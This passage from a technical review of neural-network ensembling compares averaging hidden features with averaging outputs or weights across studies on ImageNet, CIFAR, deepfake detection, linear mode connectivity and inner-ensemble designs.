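All three anchors drew on the same four trunks, so the information was available. The problem must have been in translating it for OpenDDE or in how OpenDDE's generator used it. The translations were trained only on protein complexes without small molecules. That could be part of the problem but not all of it, because OpenDDE had improved on small molecules in FoldBench with the same translations.

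### An average without translation

Averaging the features of separate networks sometimes works even without matching them first. In *Learning Rich Nearest Neighbor Representations from Self-Supervised Ensembles*, Wallace, Arpit and colleagues (2021) used networks trained on unlabeled pictures. They scaled each network's last hidden features to the same length, averaged them, and gave each new picture the class most common among its nearest training pictures. The averaged features worked better than those of a single network.

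This seems to contradict the earlier example in which averaging unmatched features made two good networks useless. The difference is that no trained layers had to read the average. A search for similar pictures needs only the distances between lists. If two networks give one picture the lists $a$ and $b$ and another picture $a'$ and $b'$, then

$$(a+b)\cdot(a'+b')=a\cdot a'+b\cdot b'+a\cdot b'+b\cdot a'.$$

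Concatenating the lists would give $a\cdot a'+b\cdot b'$, the sum of the two networks' similarities. The cross terms from averaging, $a\cdot b'$ and $b\cdot a'$, compare units with unrelated meanings. If these terms are nearly the same for all pairs of pictures, they hardly affect which pictures are closest, and the unmatched average behaves much like concatenation.

Wallace and colleagues then replaced the average with a new list of features for each picture. They adjusted this list until small networks could reconstruct every ensemble member's features from it. With an ensemble of four networks trained by the same method, this gave over 58% accuracy on ImageNet, about two percentage points more than averaging or concatenation.

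Not all of that gain came from combining networks, since the same procedure also improved the features of single networks by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With a linear classifier and carefully tuned weight penalties instead of nearest neighbours, the plain average did better than the new features. The experiment shows that an average can preserve useful information from several networks, but it does not test whether later layers can use that information to correct errors.

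### Separate runs learn features for other tasks

Concatenating the features of separate networks brought only modest gains in the ImageNet test described in the first section. Zhang and Bottou found much larger gains when they used the same features for a different task.

Their theory explains the difference. Let $C^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach with a set of features $\Phi$. Two sets carry equivalent information about a task if combining them does not help:

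$$C^*(\Phi_1)=C^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)=C^*(\Phi_2).$$

Zhang and Bottou prove that this holds whenever both sets are the best possible for the task. In that case, averaging the outputs of the two best classifiers brings no gain either. But features that are equivalent for one task can differ in value for another. For example, wheels and windows may be equally useful for identifying cars, but only wheels would help identify bicycles.

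The researchers trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different random seeds, then fitted a new linear classifier to the features for each task. One task was to identify plants and animals in the iNaturalist image collection.

| Features from | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% |
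| Four networks trained as one | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% |
| Ten networks trained separately | 235 million | 78.36% | 49.65% |

The wide network was the best on ImageNet but hardly better than a single ordinary network on iNaturalist. Separate training produced more features that were useful for the new task. When four networks trained as one, a classifier using only one branch's features reached 74.33% accuracy on ImageNet's training pictures, while classifiers using any of the other three branches alone stayed below 10%.

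A larger set of features also made results steadier under distribution shift. In an experiment with tumour images, the training data came from three hospitals and the test data from another. Accuracy averaged 66.6% with features from one network and 76.5% with features from 20, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 9.8 points to 0.5.

This is strong evidence that separate runs learn different things, but weaker evidence for combining features instead of outputs. Zhang and Bottou also fitted a classifier to each network's features and averaged the predictions. This did better than one classifier on all the features for some tasks and worse for others. When they first fine-tuned each network for the new task, averaging the predictions was almost as good as using one classifier on all the features.

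### Features against a strong combination of predictions

The medical experiment lacked a well-fitted combination of outputs as a control. A study of deepfake detectors shows how much such a control can matter. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell, 2026) compares two ways of combining 21 trained networks that judge whether a picture is real or fake. One uses only the networks' predictions, and the other uses the features from their last hidden layer.

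To combine the detectors' predictions, they tried about 20 methods, from plain averaging to decision trees that learned when to trust which detector. They used whichever method did best on the test data, which biases the comparison in favour of combining predictions. For features, the main method was a simple linear classifier on the concatenated lists. They also checked whether the results carried over to new kinds of fakes by leaving out one picture generator at a time while training the combiners, then testing on that generator's pictures.

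They measured success by the probability that a fake picture receives a higher "fake" score than a real one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detectors combined | Best combination of predictions | Linear classifier on features |
|---|---|---|
| Six designs, same training data | 0.817 | 0.898 |
| One design, four sets of training data | 0.921 | 0.846 |
| Four strong detectors | 0.910 | 0.850 |
| Six weakest detectors | 0.721 | 0.619 |

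Features did better only for the group with six different designs. Their advantage was 0.081 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.140), and they did better on seven of the eight generators. But with only eight generators, a stricter paired test gave a 5.5% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

In the other groups, features did worse on average. A linear classifier on concatenated features can reproduce an average of the logits, as the first section showed, but it can also learn details that are useful only for the generators in its training data.

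For the six designs, combining the features with a network of about 3.5 million parameters worked no better than using the linear classifier, which has about 10,000. The advantage therefore seems to come from information in the features, not from a more powerful combiner. Much of that information can be kept in just 12 numbers. Pereira and colleagues reduced each detector's features to two numbers chosen to separate real from fake pictures, and the resulting 12 scored 0.880, close to the 0.898 for all 9,984 features. Twelve numbers chosen without using the labels scored only 0.730.

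The measured advantage of combining features depends on the method it is compared with. In an easier test, where many test pictures also appeared in the training data, the six designs scored 0.682 with plain averaging of probabilities. Fitting the weights raised this to 0.787, and the best combination of predictions reached 0.860. The linear classifier on features scored 0.966, which was 0.284 above plain averaging but only 0.105 above the best combination of predictions. For the four detectors of one design, however, fitting the weights lowered the score from 0.868 to 0.836.

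The deepfake study has a strong output baseline, which both averaging experiments lack. But it concatenates features instead of averaging them and trains a new classifier, so it cannot show whether an existing network would correct its errors if given another network's features partway through.

| Experiment | Combining point | What continues | Main rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guijt and colleagues, medical images | Average at one matched pair of layers | Both networks | Plain average of outputs | Better on three of four data sets when placed late, but worst at the last position |
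| Guijt and colleagues, 2024 stitching study | Switches at many layers, no averaging | Parts of one or both networks | Original networks and their ensemble | Similar benefits to an ensemble with less computation, but smaller gains on test data |
| Jang and colleagues | Average between trunk and generator | The anchor's generator | Most confident of 100 structures | Better in 18 of 24 comparisons |
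| Wallace and colleagues | Unmatched average at the last hidden layer | None | Single networks | Better |
| Zhang and Bottou | Concatenation at the last hidden layer | A new linear classifier | Wider networks and averaged classifiers | Much better than wider networks on new tasks, mixed against averaged classifiers |
| Pereira and colleagues | Concatenation at the last hidden layer | A new linear classifier | Best of about 20 combinations of predictions | Better for one of four groups |

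## Does averaging weights, or training parallel branches, give the same benefit?

Two other techniques come close to feature averaging. Averaging the weights of two networks sometimes also averages their features at every layer. The other technique puts several copies of a layer inside one network, trains them together and averages their features. Both provide only indirect evidence about feature averaging, because neither gives a trained network the features of a separately trained one.

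### When averaged weights give averaged features

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but there are two known ways to make pairs that can be averaged successfully. In "spawning", researchers train one network briefly, copy it, and finish training the copies separately, with different random orders and alterations of the examples. Alternatively, they train two networks independently and then reorder the units of one to match the other, which doesn't change what the reordered network computes. A pair has "linear mode connectivity" if every weighted average of their weights gives a network with about the same error as the originals.

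Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined the hidden features of such averaged networks. They found a stronger property, which they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. Let $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ be the features at layer $\ell$ of a network with weights $\theta$. Then, for every layer and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$c\,f^{(\ell)}\bigl(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\bigr)=\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B),$$

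where $c$ is a positive number, close to 1 in most of their tests. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the network with averaged weights has the averaged features.

This is surprising, since a network is far from linear in its weights. Zhou and colleagues derive it from two conditions. The first is commutativity. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two networks' features at one layer, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the weights that lead to the next, then

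$$W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B=W_Ah_B+W_Bh_A,$$

so exchanging the features leaves the sum unchanged. We can also write this as $(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)=0$. For two networks, the mean of $W_Ah_A$ and $W_Bh_B$ equals $\bar W\bar h+\tfrac14(W_A-W_B)(h_A-h_B)$, where bars denote means. Commutativity therefore removes the covariance between weights and features that made feature averaging differ from output averaging in the previous theory.

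The other condition, weak additivity, is that replacing negative numbers with zero gives the same result whether it is done before or after averaging the two networks' values. If a unit has the value 2 in one network and 4 in the other, both orders give 3. If the values are 2 and −4, averaging first gives −1, which becomes 0, while averaging last gives 1. The condition therefore holds when the same units are positive in both networks.

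The proof goes layer by layer. Both networks receive the same picture, so the property holds at the input. If the averaged network has the features $\bar h$ at some layer, its next weighted sums are $\bar W\bar h+\bar b$. These are the averages of the two networks' own sums, by commutativity. Replacing negative numbers with zero then gives the average of their next features, by weak additivity, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

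The averaged network outputs the average of the two networks' logits, so this single network gives the same result as an output ensemble of the two. Its error rate is at most the sum of theirs, because if both networks give the right class the highest logit, so does their average. Its error rate can also be lower than either network's. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, network A's logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 3 and 0, and network B's are 2, 0 and 3. Both networks are wrong, but the average logits are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the averaged network answers "cat".

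The same proof shows that if the property holds exactly, we can average the features at any hidden layer, pass them through later layers with averaged weights, and still get the average of the logits. Combining the networks early in this way therefore corrects no errors that averaging their outputs would miss.

### How closely the property holds

Zhou and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they trained one network for 5 of 160 passes through the data, then copied it and trained the copies separately. At nearly all layers, the weight-averaged network's features pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' features, although those features clearly differed from each other. Independently trained pairs did not behave this way unless the researchers matched their units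 first. Even then, the ResNet-20s had to be 32 times as wide as usual, and no reordering of units made VGG networks suitable for averaging.

In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues connected the first layers of one spawned network to the later layers of the other without a stitching layer. Two VGG-16s had error rates of 6.87% and 7.10%. The joined network's error ranged from 6.88% to 11.84%, depending on where they were joined, and was highest when they were joined after the fifth of 13 convolutional layers. For ResNet-20s with errors of 8.69% and 8.58%, the range was 8.99% to 13.35%. Zhou and colleagues describe these errors as close to the originals, but the worst cases show that the networks' features are not interchangeable at every layer.

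### Very wide networks keep their features apart

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without matching their units. When they made ordinary networks 16 or 32 times wider, averaging the weights of two of them lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on handwritten digits, 2.5 on pictures of clothing, and 1.3 (VGG-11) and 2.7 (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10. Matching the units first gave better results only on the digits. Even randomly reordering one network's units before averaging left accuracy high.

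The features of the averaged network followed a different rule:

$$f^{(\ell)}\bigl(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\bigr)=\lambda^\ell f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\lambda)^\ell f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B).$$

With equal weights, each network's contribution halves at every layer, so after ten layers it is 1/1,024 of its original size instead of one half.

Commutativity fails in these networks. Instead, each network's weights almost ignore the other's features, so $W_Ah_B$ and $W_Bh_A$ are both close to zero. Then

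$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)(h_A+h_B)\approx\tfrac12(W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B),$$

which explains the halving. Ito and colleagues trace this to the training. With strong weight decay, only a few of the many units in a wide layer are very active, and these are mostly different units in the two networks. Adding the two lists of features therefore keeps them nearly separate, much as concatenation would. When the researchers used weight decay 30 times weaker, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 lost this property, and averaging their weights made them much less accurate.

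Shrinking all logits by the same factor makes the leading class's probability too low, though it doesn't change the predicted class. Logits of 4 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 98%, while 0.4 and 0 give it only 60%. Ito and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, which also brought the loss close to that of the original networks.

The rule also greatly amplifies any imbalance in the average. For two ten-layer networks, averaging their weights 60:40 gives the first network $0.6^{10}/(0.6^{10}+0.4^{10})$, or about 98%, of the influence on the final logits.

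Feature averaging would work poorly for such networks. If A's next layer received the plain average $\tfrac12(h_A+h_B)$, it would compute about $\tfrac12W_Ah_A$, which is A's own signal at half strength with nothing from B. Network B could not correct A's mistake, even though averaging all the weights works well. Successful weight averaging therefore does not by itself show that one network can use the other's features.

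### Averaging one layer at a time

In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues averaged the weights of a single layer across networks and took all the other layers from one of them. With ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, averaging all the weights raised the loss a lot, but averaging any one layer did not. This held whether the networks differed in their starting weights, in the order of the examples, or in which part of the data they had trained on.

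The researchers then averaged more and more layers at once. The middle layers caused the rise in loss, not the first or last ones. A small language model with 12 layers also mostly tolerated averaging a single layer. The exceptions were some early layers when the starting weights differed and the training steps were small, and the last layer when it shared its weights with the first.

Part of the explanation is that a layer's weighted sums depend linearly on its weights. Adilova and colleagues prove that in a network without nonlinear steps, the squared error is convex in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a layer in network A with the average of A's and B's versions gives an error no higher than the mean of A's original error and its error with B's version of the layer.

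But the transplanted layer may work very badly, and then the guarantee is weak. Suppose a network has only two weights, and their product should be 1. Network A has 0.5 and 2, and network B has 2 and 0.5, so both are perfect. Averaging both weights gives 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, with a squared error of 0.32. Averaging only the second weight in A gives 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.63, with an error of 0.14. Averaging only the first weight in A gives 1.25 × 2 = 2.5, with an error of 2.25.

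Averaging one layer's weights also differs from averaging its features. The new layer computes $\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)h_A$, so B's weights process A's features, and whatever B's early layers would have detected is missing. If the result is still accurate, this may be because A tolerates a change in one layer. Adilova and colleagues found that more robust networks tolerated averaging better. In tests where several parties trained on their own data and shared only weights, the choice of which layers to average did not significantly affect accuracy.

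### Accuracy compared with an output ensemble

To test how much of the ensemble's gain remains, Morelli and Eckstein trained pairs of networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair used the same training data and differed only in their random seeds.

| Units per hidden layer | Better single network | Plain weight average | Weight average after matching | Partial fusion, 40% more units | Output ensemble |
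|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95.2% | 20.6% | 64.7% | 85.0% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 97.1% | 60.6% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| 400 | 97.4% | 56.5% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Even after matching, the weight average never outperformed the better single network. Partial fusion, which merges only the most similar units, recovers some of the loss. It chooses the set of pairs whose weights have the smallest total squared distance, then averages the weights within each pair. Partial fusion was as accurate as the ensemble with 400 units per layer, but more than ten points worse with 25.

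Plain averaging did not keep improving with width here, unlike in the experiments by Ito and colleagues, who widened their networks much further and trained them with strong weight decay. Morelli and Eckstein also saw signs that training matters. They trained ResNet-18s in two ways, both reaching about 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Merging matched networks reduced accuracy only slightly under one training method, but accuracy fell to about 80% under the other, which used one-fifth as much weight decay. Batch size and training time also differed, so weight decay may not be the only reason.

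The result mentioned in the first section, where partial fusion nearly matched the ensemble, comes from two networks trained on different data. The first had all the pictures of one digit, such as 4, and a tenth of the pictures of the other digits. The second had the remaining pictures, which included none of that digit. With equal weights, full merging reached 84.1%, partial fusion 87.4% and the ensemble 88.1%. But the first network alone reached 93.8%, so equal weighting was a poor choice for all three methods, as it was for some of the medical images.

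But after a little extra training on 1% of the full data, partial fusion reached 96.1% and the ensemble 96.5%, compared with 94.4% for the first network after the same extra training. On CIFAR-10, with two ResNet-18s each trained mostly on half of the classes, partial fusion was much further behind the ensemble, at 83.4% compared with 91.3% before extra training.

### Repairing the scale, or sharing a start

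Averaging matched features shrinks them when they agree only partly, and merged networks have the same problem. REPAIR, a method by Keller Jordan and colleagues, rescales the merged network's weighted sums before each nonlinear step. For example, if merging reduced a unit's standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, multiplying its values by 1.25 would restore it. Morelli and Eckstein note that such rescaling significantly improves merged networks.

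Weights are also easier to average when the networks start from the same pretrained network. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups", which average the weights of several networks fine-tuned from such a shared start with different training settings. According to Zhou and colleagues, this improved performance. The shared pretraining plays the same role as the first few passes in spawning.

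If fine-tuned networks also have layerwise linear feature connectivity, a soup approximates their output ensemble with less compute. Zhou and colleagues tested only networks trained from scratch, so this remains a guess. Cai and colleagues write that soups work when the networks' weights lie close together, but that some combinations collapse and nobody can yet predict from theory which will succeed.

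Networks that separate later in training usually make more similar predictions, so the shared start that makes their weights easy to average may also limit how much averaging helps.

### Copies of a layer inside one network

Training several copies of a layer together avoids the matching problem. The next layer receives only their average, so the copies learn features that make sense when averaged. But each copy no longer has to be useful by itself. The copies may instead make large errors that cancel out, which is a hidden-layer version of learner collusion.

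In *IEA*, Mohamed, Hua and colleagues (2018) replaced each convolutional layer in an image network with three copies. Each copy had its own weights, normalization and nonlinear step, and the next layer received the average of the three outputs. The table compares this network's error rates with those of one ordinary network and an output ensemble of three networks.

| Data and network | One network | Three copies of each layer | Output ensemble of three |
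|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10.58% | 9.58% | 9.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 9.39% | 8.87% | 7.69% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 13.50% | 10.41% | 10.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 4.29% | 3.29% | 3.81% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 22.56% | 18.03% | 19.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt | 20.43% | 17.67% | 18.28% |
| Rotated digits, one layer | 47.06% | 21.18% | 45.61% |

The copies always did better than a single network. They beat the output ensemble for two of seven designs on CIFAR-10 and for both designs on CIFAR-100. A network with the copies took about three times as long to run as an ordinary one, so neither method was much faster than the other.

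This doesn't prove that averaging features works better than averaging outputs, because the extra copies also let the network compute more complicated functions. For example, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has one bend in its graph, while an average of three such units can have three.

Results on the rotated digits suggest that this matters a lot. Averaging three separate one-layer networks barely reduced the error, so differences between training runs cannot have caused most of the improvement. Another one-layer network of similar size passed on the highest of three values instead of their average. Its error was 21.86%, almost as low as with averaging. A comparison with ordinary networks that have three times as many units per layer would help separate the two explanations.

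Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks still helped when each network already contained jointly trained copies. An ensemble of three such Wide ResNets lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 18.03% to 15.84%. The three networks therefore made different errors, which the copies within each network had not removed.

### When the copies collapse into one layer

In a later design, Mohamed, Sadiq and colleagues (2020), in *Inner Ensemble Networks*, averaged the copies before the nonlinear step instead of after it. With four copies,

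$$\tfrac14(W_1h+W_2h+W_3h+W_4h)=\tfrac14(W_1+W_2+W_3+W_4)h.$$

After training, a single layer with the averaged weights can therefore replace all four and give the same output, so the finished network is no larger than an ordinary one.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered the error of a ResNet-56 from 8.38% to 6.93% and that of a VGG-16 from 7.00% to 6.80%, but it raised the error of a small DenseNet from 7.20% to 7.50%. Output ensembles of four ordinary networks did better for all three designs, with errors of 5.68%, 5.61% and 5.46% respectively. When the researchers instead averaged the weights of separately trained networks, the error was about 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

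The paper attributes the gain to lower variance, calculating that $m$ copies in each of $L$ layers reduce variance by a factor of $m^{L-1}$. But this calculation concerns the size of the signals in an untrained network with random weights, and the method uses larger starting weights to undo the reduction. The formula therefore doesn't show that errors in the trained network's predictions cancel.

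The copies do not behave like separate estimates during training, because each receives the same input and a quarter of the gradient that a single layer would. Under plain gradient descent, their average changes exactly as a single layer would with steps a quarter as large. Weight decay still acts on each copy at full strength, so it is four times as strong relative to the gradient. These changes may explain some of the improvement.

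### Sharing the early layers

Another compromise is to share some layers and keep the rest separate. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) built "TreeNets", in which all members share the first layers and then split into branches. Each branch has its own loss, and the shared layers learn from all the branches at once. The ensemble averages the branches' predictions.

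With five branches of a network similar to AlexNet, accuracy on ImageNet depended on where the network split:

| Shared convolutional layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary ensemble) | 59.47% |
| First only | 59.62% |
| First two | 59.32% |
| First three | 58.39% |
| First four | 57.73% |
| All five | 55.25% |
| One ordinary network | 56.79% |

A flaw in a shared layer affects every branch. Sharing one or two layers between branches made almost no difference, but sharing three lost about 40% of the ensemble's gain over one network. When the branches shared all five convolutional layers, they did worse than a single ordinary network.

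Sharing layers improved accuracy in another design, Network in Network. An ordinary ensemble of four networks reached 64.08%, and the best TreeNet reached 65.69% with 7% fewer parameters. Lee and colleagues report that individual branches were 2 to 3 points more accurate than separately trained networks, perhaps because several branches helped train the shared layers. The improvement therefore came from more accurate branches, and averaging them added somewhat less than averaging did in the ordinary ensemble.

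Training all members on the loss of their average prediction worked poorly here too, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. So members can share early layers and still make different errors, as long as each branch is trained to give good answers by itself.

The split points also suggest where feature averaging might be useful. If an ensemble performs almost as well when its members share the first two layers, separate versions of those layers probably add few independent errors for averaging to cancel. This fits the medical experiments by Guijt and colleagues, in which averaging features early in the network helped little.
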